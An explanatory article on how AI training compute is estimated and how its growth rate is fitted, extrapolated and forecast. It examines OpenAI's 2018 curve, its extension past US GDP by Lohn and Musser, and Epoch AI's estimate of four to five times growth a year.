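# Forecasts and extrapolations in claims about AI training-compute growth

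## Training compute, growth rates and kinds of claims about the future

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is one of the three technical inputs to modern AI, along with data and algorithms, and the easiest to quantify. Developers have multiplied the compute used for their largest models year after year since about 2010, and more compute has generally produced better models. Compute also now figures in regulation. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why compute appeals to regulators: large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips in a power-hungry data centre, so outsiders can detect it, and a government can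 keep chips from a buyer far more easily than data or a finished model.

Training compute keeps rising, so a law or budget based on it also depends on some view of next year's figure. Policy papers often express that view as a single growth rate, such as fivefold a year, but an author can mean at least five different things by such a rate.

### Estimating compute

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. This count is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures speed. Some authors instead use the petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^20 FLOP.

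Many developers do not publish the figure, so others have to estimate it. Two methods do most of the work in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a public database of more than 3,200 models that this nonprofit research institute maintains. One starts from the model. For every token of training text (a word or part of one), each of the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many again, so for a language model:

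compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

The other method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI puts the usual range for large runs at 30–50%. Utilisation is this low because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

An Italian language model makes a convenient example, since its developers published nearly everything. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, report about 235,000 chip-hours of main training on Nvidia A100 chips, which have a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s, at 21% utilisation:

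235,000 × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.21 ≈ 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The model has 16 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for any one token, and it was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. Counting operations therefore gives 6 × 3 × 10^9 × 2.5 × 10^12 = 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth lower. The two estimates may not be independent, because engineers normally calculate this kind of utilisation figure by counting the model's operations. OpenAI made a cleaner check in its 2018 analysis of compute trends. It applied both methods to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, with an assumed utilisation of 33%, and got 0.0058 and 0.0054 petaflop/s-days.

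Most estimates are rougher than that. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Epoch AI grades its own entries and expects, with 90% confidence, that the true value lies within a factor of 3 for a "confident" entry, 10 for a "likely" one and 31 for a "speculative" one. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, usually falls in the last group because the estimate rests on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. When there are no such reports, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from a model's test scores. How much these errors matter depends on how the estimate is used. The Italian model's total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP is about 1/175 of the EU line, so a tenfold error would still leave it below the line, but for a model near the line, a threefold error could decide whether the law applies.

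### Fitting a growth rate

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected training-compute estimates for 123 notable systems since 1952, ranging from about 3 × 10^4 to 8 × 10^23 FLOP. On a linear chart one metre high, a model with a thousandth of the largest model's compute would sit a millimetre above the bottom, and nearly all of the history would lie below that. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upwards multiplies compute by ten and growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line.

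To find the line, they fit

log₁₀(C) = a + b·t

where C is a model's training compute and t its release date in years. The usual procedure chooses a and b so that the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible. The slope b is the number of powers of ten gained each year, which the literature calls orders of magnitude, and the growth factor is 10^b. The doubling time follows from asking how many months of growth multiply compute by two:

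doubling time in months = 12 × log(2) / log(growth factor)

Compute that grows fivefold a year doubles every 5.2 months (12 × 0.301 / 0.699). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models, here the five largest at any time, has grown 5x a year since 2020, and also gives this rate as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months. OpenAI's 2018 doubling time of 3.4 months converts to 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5x a year.

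Small differences in these growth rates compound. OpenAI also described its trend as roughly tenfold a year, but over six years, growth at 11.5x a year produces more than twice the increase that 10x does. Rounding a slope to 0.6 instead of 0.7 changes a ten-year calculation by a factor of ten. At 5x a year, a threefold error in a single estimate equals about eight months of growth, and a 31-fold error equals more than two years.

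A good fit is weak evidence of how long the line will stay straight, because an S-shaped curve is also nearly straight on a logarithmic scale in its early part, before it levels off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives an example from AI capabilities rather than training compute. The evaluation organisation METR had described its measurements as exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that the steepest point had already passed. They did this to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a forecast of their own.

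### Five meanings of "training compute grows 5x a year"

Written out in full, the sentence could become any of these:

- Record of the past: from 2020 to 2026, the training compute of the five largest language models grew about fivefold a year.
- Extrapolation: if that trend continues unchanged, the largest training run in January 2028 will use about 3 × 10^28 FLOP.
- Projection: if developers multiply their spending on the largest runs by 3.5 each year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, training compute will grow about fivefold a year.
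- Feasibility estimate: there will be enough chips, power and money for training compute to grow fivefold a year until 2028.
- Forecast: there is an 80% probability that training compute will grow between fourfold and sixfold a year until 2028.

The record of past growth rests on the database and the fit. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x for the past growth factor. Only new information about the past could overturn this claim, such as a developer disclosing that a famous model used a tenth of the estimated compute, or a researcher finding large models that the database had missed. The record would still be true if growth stopped tomorrow. The word "grows" is the problem, because it has no end date. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz saw the same problem in population statistics. He wrote in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* (1984) that growth rates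 and doubling times are implicit projections: they encourage readers to assume that the rate will last, but let the author later deny having suggested it.

The extrapolation applies the fitted growth rate to a starting point. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 5x a year for two and a half years multiplies that by 56, which gives 2.8 × 10^28 FLOP. (At 4x the answer is 1.6 × 10^28, and at 6x it is 4.4 × 10^28.) If the largest run in January 2028 is a tenth of the 5x figure, the trend has probably broken. That wouldn't show the extrapolation to be wrong, because it only gives the value for an unbroken trend. A mistake in the fit, the starting point or the arithmetic would make it wrong.

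The projection above uses two more figures from Epoch AI's dashboard, the yearly growth in training costs and the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar since 2023. Their product is 5.2. An author defending the projection has to show that its conclusion follows from its conditions, but not that the conditions will come true. The projection fails if both conditions hold and compute still grows at some other rate, perhaps because utilisation collapses as clusters get larger.

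Feasibility claims are about how much compute a training run could use, given limits such as the supply of chips and electricity. Epoch AI expects Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building, to have the capacity of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so at 40% utilisation the site could do about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That is a little under half of the extrapolated figure for the same month, though a longer run, several linked sites or lower-precision arithmetic could close the gap. The estimate would still hold if Meta divided the site among many smaller jobs, as it may well do, but it would be wrong if the chips or the electricity failed to arrive, or if engineers could not make so many chips work on one model.

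A forecast combines everything above with a judgement about what investors, developers and governments will do. A miss counts against the forecast, whatever the cause. When the forecast gives probabilities, one miss proves little, since an 80% range should miss one time in five. Readers therefore have to judge the forecaster over many forecasts, and such a track record hardly exists yet in this field. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of forecasting about advanced AI.

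### When a condition fails

Suppose that investors lose patience in 2027 and spending on the largest runs rises by only 1.5x a year, while chips improve as before. Compute then grows by 1.5 × 1.49, about 2.2x a year. Someone who had forecast 5x was wrong, and it is no defence that the investors were to blame, because foreseeing the investors was part of the job. Someone who had published the projection was not wrong. That person had said what would follow from 3.5x spending growth, and spending did not grow 3.5x. The four possible cases, for a plain forecast of 5x, are these:

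| | Compute grows about 5x a year | Compute grows about 2.2x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | Projection and forecast both succeed | Projection and forecast both fail |
| A condition fails | Forecast succeeds; projection untested | Forecast fails; projection untested |

One objection is that this is too lenient on people who publish projections. In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, Keyfitz (1982) raised it about his own profession. He wrote that official demographers protect themselves by calling their numbers projections, yet they often state the assumptions vaguely or leave them out, and everyone uses the results as forecasts anyway. So he decided to judge them as forecasts. It seems fair to treat projections of AI compute the same way, because when an author writes "on current trends" and lists no conditions, readers can test only the outcome.

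In practice, authors move from one kind of claim to another within a few lines. Epoch AI reports the record of 5x growth on its dashboard and adds in the next paragraph that these trends "appear set to continue through 2030", which is a soft forecast without a probability. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path to AI beyond human ability, links the two kinds of claim directly, stating that steady past growth "allows for extrapolation-based forecasts". An extrapolation can be the basis of a forecast, but a forecast also needs a reason to expect the trend to persist, and steady past growth is only part of such a reason.

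### What a lawmaker or regulator needs

A legislature might set a compute threshold at 100 times the largest training run to date so that it covers only future models. Developers would reach it in a little under three years if training compute grew 5x a year, but in almost six if it grew 2.2x. A legislature that mistook the 5x projection for a forecast would plan for three years, even though nobody had predicted that spending would keep rising fast enough to sustain that rate.

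A regulator can use the record to count the models that a threshold already covers, but needs a forecast to decide how many evaluators to hire for the year after next. The forecast should preferably include a range, because leaving a dangerous model unexamined for lack of staff would be worse than wasting some salaries on spare staff. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a National Academies study of population forecasting, advises tilting policy towards avoiding the bad outcome when uncertainty is large, rather than following the middle figure. A feasibility estimate can mark the top of the range, but a regulator who took it for the expected value would probably hire too many people.

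For some decisions, a projection is more useful than a forecast. A government considering export controls on chips wants to know how compute would grow with and without them. A single forecast cannot show this, because it already includes a guess about what the government will decide. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that officials who are told an event has a 20% chance of happening learn little about whether anything they do would change that chance, so they recommend building forecasts around conditional questions.

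## OpenAI's 2018 curve and its extension past US GDP

On 16 May 2018, OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the best-known early curve of training compute in a blog post, *AI and compute* (2018). Six weeks later, OpenAI's chief technology officer quoted the curve's growth rate to Congress. In 2022, two analysts at Georgetown University extended the curve to the point where a single training run would cost more than US annual GDP, to show that the trend could not continue indefinitely.

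### How OpenAI drew the line

Each point on the chart is the compute used to train one model, from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind announced in October 2017. OpenAI chose to measure compute per model, rather than the speed of a chip or the size of the largest data centre, because it seemed most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The sample includes results that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough detail to estimate that compute. Sevilla and colleagues count 15 systems. The line of best fit shows compute doubling every 3.4 months, and AlphaGo Zero used more than 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. Compute would have grown only 7x over the period if it had followed Moore's law, the observation that chips double in power about every two years.

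The individual estimates may be off by a factor of two or three, but the total increase is so large that such errors hardly change the doubling time. If OpenAI's estimate was three times too low for AlexNet and three times too high for AlphaGo Zero, the true increase between them would be about 33,000x and the doubling time about 4.1 months. Errors of the same size in the other direction would give a doubling time of 2.9 months.

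The choice of models matters more. "A lot of compute for its time" leaves room for judgement, and the sample includes DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games with about 1/200 of the compute that AlexNet had used a year earlier. A low point near the start makes a fitted line steeper, as does a high point at the end, where AlphaGo Zero used more than 20 times as much compute as the largest system in the sample from the year before. The curve records big experiments, so it leaves out some important results that needed little compute, which OpenAI listed separately. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models. That work used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 1/20,000 of AlphaGo Zero's figure.

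OpenAI said the growth came mainly from researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, though faster chips also helped. Between 2012 and 2014, most results used one to eight graphics chips (GPUs), and in the next two years large ones used 10 to 100. After that, new training methods let researchers spread a run over many more GPUs. The trend therefore depended partly on rising budgets. A budget that starts at the price of a gaming computer can grow tenfold several times before it needs management approval, but it can't do so indefinitely.

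### What OpenAI wrote about the future

A short passage headed "Looking forward" contains nearly everything OpenAI had to say about whether the trend would last. Its sentences, together with the opening of the post, make several different kinds of claim:

| What OpenAI wrote, in substance | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest runs has doubled every 3.4 months since 2012 | Record | Better data on the models |
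| New AI chips, and ways of combining parallel training methods, could keep the trend going | Reasons for continuation | Evidence that the chips or methods could not work |
| The world spends $1 trillion a year on hardware, so absolute limits are far away | Feasibility estimate | A much lower limit |
| Cost and physics will eventually limit the trend | Forecast without a date | Nothing, within any fixed period |
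| It would be a mistake to be confident that the trend won't continue in the short term | Statement about confidence | Strong evidence in 2018 of an imminent stop |
| Past trends are not enough to predict how long this one will last | Caveat about extrapolation | A reliable method of predicting from the trend alone |
| Work on safety and malicious use should start now | Policy advice | Proof that rapid progress was not a serious possibility |

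The sentence about confidence comes closest to a forecast, but it commits OpenAI to very little. If being confident means being at least 90% sure, OpenAI was saying only that nobody should put the chance of a stop at 90% or more, which leaves the chance of continuation anywhere above 10%. Someone who gave the trend a 15% chance of surviving another year could agree with that, as could someone who gave it 85%. OpenAI also didn't specify how long "short term" was. In an addendum about older systems, it used the same construction, saying that it was very uncertain about future compute but found it difficult to be confident that the rapid increase would stop.

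OpenAI's policy advice doesn't depend on a forecast. OpenAI argued that even a reasonable potential for rapid gains in capability made it critical to start work on safety and misuse. This is an argument for precaution, so a modest probability of such gains is enough to support it. In the addendum, OpenAI said governments should consider more funding for academic AI research because some of that research was becoming expensive, a reason that rests only on the record to date.

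So the post is not a forecast. Every sentence in the table would still have been defensible if the largest training runs had stopped growing on 17 May 2018. But a reader could easily take the post as a forecast, because the chart climbs steeply to its right-hand edge and the reasons given for continued growth are specific and near-term, while the limits are vague and distant. OpenAI also wrote that it was worth preparing for systems far beyond those of the day "as long as this trend continues", and a hurried reader may take that condition as an assurance that the trend would continue.

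80,000 Hours interviewed the post's co-author in 2020 for *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. The interviewer, Arden Koehler, said the post gave reasons to believe the trend "is going to continue", where the post itself says "could continue". Hernandez replied that some of the many firms designing AI chips might succeed, but offered no view on how long the trend would last. Asked what the finding implied for the speed of AI progress, Hernandez called it a modest update towards faster progress and said the answer depended on what one already believed. Hernandez was much surer that governments should give academics large amounts of compute, and argued that governments would likewise not want every particle accelerator to be in private hands.

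### The version Congress heard

OpenAI gave its 2018 forecast in congressional testimony. On 26 June, Greg Brockman, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, testified before two subcommittees of the U.S. House science committee. According to the hearing transcript, he cited the study and then said that, using only proven hardware, "we expect this to continue for the next five years".

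Brockman's written statement is more careful than the spoken version. *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* (2018) includes the sentence "We expect this trend to continue", with no date. The next paragraph estimates that current technology allows substantial increases in compute each year for at least five years, but gives no rate. In the spoken version, Brockman combined the expectation, the five years and a rate into a plain forecast that compute would double every 3.5 months (the figure he used) until 2023.

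Brockman told the members that the growth so far was like a phone battery's life going from one day to 800 years, and that in five more years the battery would last 100 million years. The second step is a factor of 125,000, close to the 145,000 that doubling every 3.5 months for five years produces. Multiplying AlphaGo Zero's roughly 1,860 petaflop/s-days by 125,000 gives about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for the largest run in mid-2023. The largest known model by then was GPT-4, which was the first at the scale of 10^25 FLOP according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, so the forecast was about 1,000 times too high.

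Members of Congress had little chance of noticing the difference between this forecast and the post it was based on. Brockman's main recommendation to them was that government should measure AI progress so that planning could be based on forecasts rather than intuition.

### Two readings from 2018

Ryan Carey tested the trend against budgets within two months of its publication. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the forecasting project AI Impacts, combined two rates. The compute in the largest experiment was rising tenfold about every 0.97 years, and the price of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and asked when this growth would hit a ceiling:

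- A technology company spending $20 billion, about the whole yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years.
- The US government, spending 1% of GDP as it had on the Manhattan Project, would reach $200 billion in 5 to 6 years.
- Special hardware that made compute another thousand times cheaper would add 3 to 4 years.

Hence Carey's conclusion that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. (The arithmetic contains a slip. Carey subtracted the yearly fall in prices from 0.97, which is the number of years per tenfold rise, when the calculation needs the number of tenfold rises per year. The corrected cost grows tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, which brings the first two limits forward by three to six months and leaves the overall range about where it was.)

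Carey correctly described these feasibility estimates as upper bounds that did not rule out an earlier end to the trend, whether sudden or gradual. They still cast doubt on Brockman's forecast, which Carey called bold in a footnote. On Carey's figures, private companies would have dropped out before the five years were up, and the government could have continued for only about one year more. But another 3.5 years of the trend would still take the largest experiment past 7 million petaflop/s-days, Carey's middle estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for the first eighteen years of life.

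Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018) drew a more pessimistic conclusion about AI progress from the same chart, which many people took as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner. Garfinkel argued that observers had already seen the progress of 2012 to 2017, and OpenAI had shown that it took far more compute than they thought. Each unit of compute must therefore have produced less progress than they had assumed, and compute growth this fast would be harder to sustain. If compute was a main driver of progress, people should expect progress to slow fairly soon, and to be disappointed by how far the field had got by then. Garfinkel compared this to drug research, where exponentially rising spending with no increase in the rate of discovery isn't considered a reason for optimism.

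One reply to this argument is that much more capable systems become easy to train beyond some threshold, such as the compute of a human brain. Faster growth would then mean reaching the threshold sooner, whatever the returns had been before then. Garfinkel considered this reply and doubted that anyone could make every step of it convincing. The argument about sustainability has held up better than the one about returns. Growth in compute slowed, as Garfinkel and Carey both expected, but the capabilities of the largest models kept improving quickly.

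### The trend after 2018

Growth slowed almost at once. An independent check in 2021, which Sevilla and colleagues summarise, added seven newer models to OpenAI's sample. By its estimate, the largest model of 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. That is less than one doubling in three years, when OpenAI's rate would have produced more than ten.

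The sample partly explains why the trend appears to end in the month it was announced. Sevilla and colleagues argue that a separate group of very large models, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo, appeared around late 2015 and used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other notable systems. A line from the ordinary systems of 2012 to the very large ones of 2017 is too steep because it crosses from one group to the other, while a line that starts from AlphaGo Zero is too flat because that was the most extreme of the very large models. Within the group of very large models, they found a doubling time of about 10 months, or 2.3x a year, but with only 16 models the 95% range ran from 8 to 17 months, and they acknowledged choosing the group's members by intuition. A later Epoch AI analysis, *Training compute of frontier AI models*, also finds a slowdown after about 2018, though its date and size depend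 on how one treats the AlphaGo systems. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could increase compute quickly, whereas beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters.

### From a straight line to US GDP

In January 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how long the 3.4-month doubling trend could continue by estimating what it would cost in *AI and Compute*.

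Lohn and Musser began with the cost of renting Google's TPU v3, one of the cheapest AI chips per operation at the time. At the chip's advertised top speed, one petaflop/s-day of work would take about 57 hours and cost about $450. No chip sustains its top speed in training, so real costs would be higher. By this method, training GPT-3, which took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, would cost $1.65 million, though Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million more realistic. They kept the lower price to avoid overstating their case, since a higher one would have made the trend look even less affordable.

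Then they followed the line:

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the line | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's release, 2020 | $9.4 million (20,000 petaflop/s-days) | GPT-3 itself: $1.65 million |
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million (over 1 million petaflop/s-days) | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
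| October 2024 | About $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP |
| June 2026 | The whole of US GDP | |

Lohn and Musser found that chip prices had barely moved since 2017, but they also calculated how much falling prices would delay the crossing. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every four years, the projected cost passes US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If it doubles every two years, the date is May 2027. The delays are small because the yearly growth in cost equals the growth in compute divided by the growth in compute per dollar. Doubling every 3.4 months is 11.5x a year and doubling every two years is 1.41x, so the cost would still multiply by about 8.2 each year.

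Lohn and Musser reached a similar result from the supply of chips. They estimated that 35 million AI chips entered data centres each year and assumed that each lasted three years. By December 2025, a model on the trend line would need all of those chips for their entire working lives. The figure of 35 million was rough, and they acknowledged that it was probably too high. They had assumed that data centres took the same share of Nvidia's chips as of its revenue, although data-centre chips cost far more than those in home computers. But because the line is so steep, a tenfold error in the number of chips moves the date by only a year.

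Lohn and Musser use the extrapolation as a *reductio ad absurdum*. If compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, one training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Nobody would pay that, so compute will not keep doubling at that rate. June 2026 has now passed, and Epoch AI put the training cost of the most advanced models in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars. Quartz (2026) reported Brockman's court testimony that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on all its computing in 2026. Even that sum, which covers far more than one training run, is less than 1/500 of US GDP. Spending so far below GDP is what Lohn and Musser's argument leads one to expect.

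### Their forecast of a slowdown

Their own forecast was that the trend would last at most three more years. They thought it might already be over and had no doubt that it would end well before 2026. The GDP calculation alone allows the trend to run until 2026, so the earlier end depends on a judgement about what people would pay. They thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on a single model as on the entire search for the Higgs boson, which the trend would require by May 2023. They added that growth would probably slow rather than end abruptly.

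The paper that extended the curve past US GDP was largely describing the past by the time it was published. It says near the beginning that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" to GPT-3, yet its own figures put GPT-3 at less than a fifth of the line's value, or about eight months behind. The gap looks small because it is measured from the fitted line. Traced back from 2020 at 3.4 months per doubling, that line was at only about 35 petaflop/s-days in October 2017, and AlphaGo Zero was some 50 times above it. The line needed about 19 months to catch up with AlphaGo Zero, which hid most of the pause that the 2021 check had found by comparing one record-holder with the next.

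By the end of 2021 the gap was unmistakable. A million petaflop/s-days is about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the largest models that Sevilla and colleagues knew of in early 2022 had used about 8 × 10^23. Lohn and Musser made a kinder comparison, with a trillion-parameter model that Nvidia researchers had costed at 42,000 petaflop/s-days. Had it come out in October 2021 it would have been a year behind the line, but it was only a plan. Continuing both series gives the following picture:

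| Date | 3.4-month line (FLOP) | Largest known model (FLOP) | Line ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | 1.7 × 10^24 | GPT-3: 3.1 × 10^23 | 5.5 |
| End of 2021 | 8.6 × 10^25 | About 8 × 10^23 | About 110 |
| March 2023 | 1.7 × 10^27 | GPT-4: over 10^25 | Under 170 |
| July 2025 | 5 × 10^29 | Grok 4: about 5 × 10^26 | About 1,000 |

The forecast was right on its main point, that the 3.4-month doubling rate would end, and also right that growth would continue. Epoch AI now puts growth since 2020 at about 5x a year. Just after Lohn and Musser's warning, however, there was a burst of growth at close to the old pace. GPT-4 came a little over a year after the start of 2022 and used at least 12 times as much compute as the largest model known then. From the start of 2022 to Grok 4 in mid-2025, the largest known run grew about 600-fold.

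The forecast's weakness is that it gave no number for the new growth rate. Growth of 5x a year is a slowdown from 11.5x, but so is growth of 1.2x, and a government would prepare for these two futures quite differently. The *reductio* doesn't help decide between them, because it rules out one particular trend line and none of the shallower ones. Lohn and Musser expected progress to come to depend much more on better algorithms, more efficient hardware and specialised applications than on sheer scale, so they concluded that policy should concentrate on attracting and training researchers rather than simply outspending rivals on compute. Talent was surely worth having in any case, but a reader who took the advice to mean that compute was about to matter much less would have been badly prepared for a 600-fold increase.

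Their other advice relied less on the trend ending. They wanted researchers with small budgets to have access to large models and be taught how to use them, and they still thought public bodies should widen access to compute. OpenAI and Hernandez had also asked for more support for academics, although they were far less sure that the trend would end. Both groups could recommend this because academics had already fallen behind.

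Lohn (2023) returned to the question at the end of 2023 in *Scaling AI*, keeping only models with at least a tenth of the previous record-holder's compute. A line that bends to a shallower slope in recent years fitted these models far better than a straight line. Lohn also thought it unlikely that anyone could train a model big enough to resume the trend of the 2010s, and both points have held up.

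Lohn also suggested that developers were losing interest in larger models, but this has not held up. Lohn offered two kinds of evidence. The first was that returns were diminishing. On a set of programming problems, raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the success rate from about 65% to 75%, and a billion dollars would apparently lift it only to 80%. Lohn acknowledged, though, that even a small improvement might let a model do something valuable, which could justify paying ten times as much for it. The second was that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, downloaded small models far more often than large ones. But downloads reflect what people can run on their own machines, and are weak evidence of what the richest laboratories plan to train.

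The cost argument still holds if costs grow more slowly, but the limit comes later. Lohn took the cost of GPT-4 to be $100 million, the sum that OpenAI claimed to have spent. If the cost of the largest run grows from there at 3.5x a year, the rate on Epoch AI's current dashboard, it exceeds a GDP of $30 trillion in about 2033. At 2.4x a year, an earlier Epoch AI figure, it does so in about 2037. Costs cannot outgrow the economy forever, so this trend must also slow eventually, but GDP alone does not force it to slow before the 2030s.

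## Epoch AI's growth rate of four to five times a year

Lohn and Musser forecast in 2022 that growth in training compute would slow, but they gave no new rate. In May 2024, Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI concluded that compute was growing 4x to 5x a year, and policy papers now often use their estimate. They based this range on about a dozen lines fitted to different parts of one database. Most of the slopes fell between 3.3x and 9.5x a year, and the choice of slope makes a large difference to projections for 2030.

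### The fitted rates

The article updated the 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues, which had compute estimates for 98 notable models since 2010. By May 2024 the database had 333. A model counts as notable if it appeared in a paper with more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a well-known benchmark, has historical importance or has many users. In this article, a frontier model is one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

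Sevilla and Roldán fitted a line to the logarithm of compute for each sample. The last column below is each rate raised to the sixth power, which is how much compute would grow between 2024 and 2030 if the rate continued.

| Sample | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | 90% interval | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | From 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x | 4,800x |
| Notable models, recent | From February 2022 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x | 7,300x |
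| Frontier models | From 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | 22,000x |
| Frontier models after a slowdown, without two AlphaGo systems | From about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x | 5,500x |
| The same, with the two AlphaGo systems | From about 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x | 1,300x |
| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x | 740,000x |
| Ten largest language models after a slowdown | From mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x | 16,000x |

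Some of the intervals labeled 90% may be 80% intervals. Sevilla and Roldán call the last one a 90% interval in the text but an 80% interval in their summary. In the appendix, they describe the ranges as 80% intervals but label the columns 90%.

### Which models, and from when

The 9.5x rate for language models is the easiest to explain because it includes a period of catching up. In 2017 language models were small compared with the largest systems in other fields. Once they became popular, developers scaled them up quickly until they reached the frontier around the release of GPT-3 in mid-2020. When Sevilla and Roldán took the ten largest language models and allowed the slope to change, growth after mid-2020 came out at about 5x a year. Extending the 9.5x rate to 2030 would assume that language models keep growing at their catch-up rate after reaching the frontier.

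The growth rate also depends on the definition of a frontier model. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues turned their intuitive choice of very large models into a rule, a cut-off of 0.76 standard deviations above other models of about the same date. Applied to the 2024 data, that definition gives growth of 3.7x a year since 2010, with an interval of 3.4x to 4.0x. The top-ten definition gives 5.3x for the same period and database, and the two intervals don't overlap. Sevilla and Roldán prefer the top ten because it is simpler and depends less on outliers. They found that every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 gave between 5.15x and 5.44x, so the choice of ten makes little difference, but this doesn't establish whether a running top list is the right kind of sample.

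The choice of dates can have stranger effects. In an appendix to the 2022 study, Sevilla and colleagues split their data at the end of 2017, when OpenAI's 3.4-month trend ended:

| Period | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 9.5x |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 6.3x |
| The whole period | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.3x |

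Growth over the whole period is slower than in either half because the trend lines for the two halves don't meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. This gap comes from the mix of models in each window rather than from developers cutting their budgets. The first window ends among DeepMind's very large game-playing systems, which pull up the end of the line, while the second opens with many ordinary models. Correct arithmetic therefore gives 50% faster growth for the period since 2017 than for the full decade.

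A short window also gives an imprecise estimate. From February 2022 to May 2024, training compute for notable models grew by 4.4x a year, which Sevilla and Roldán took as a sign that the trend had held. But the interval of 1.5x to 11.8x includes both OpenAI's 2018 rate and much slower growth. Small samples have the same problem. OpenAI's five flagship GPT models suggest growth of 10.9x a year, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x, while a larger sample of OpenAI's top models gives 5.3x.

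### AlphaGo and the slowdown of 2018

Two of the frontier models, the 2017 Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, have an outsized effect on the fit. Sevilla and Roldán left both out of their preferred fit, arguing that they are untypical of modern machine learning because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. This argument is reasonable, though a reader might reply that they were still real training runs that a company paid for.

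Including the two systems makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. The effect is greater in a sample made up only of record-setting models. Sevilla and colleagues found seven such models between 2016 and 2022 with the two systems in the data and nine without them, because later models took years to beat AlphaGo Zero's record. They therefore warned against fitting trends to record-setting models, which reflect occasional expensive efforts more than the general push to larger scale.

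How much the AlphaGo systems matter depends on the shape of the line. Sevilla and Roldán tried three main shapes. A straight line has one growth rate throughout. A kinked line changes slope at some date but stays connected. A line with a jump changes slope and may also restart at a higher or lower level. (They also tried hyperbolic growth, which keeps accelerating, but it fitted the frontier models much worse than a straight line.)

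An extra kink or jump always lets a line pass closer to the points, so the comparison needs a penalty for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) provides one. For errors that follow a normal distribution it is, up to a constant,

BIC = n × ln(mean squared error) + k × ln(n)

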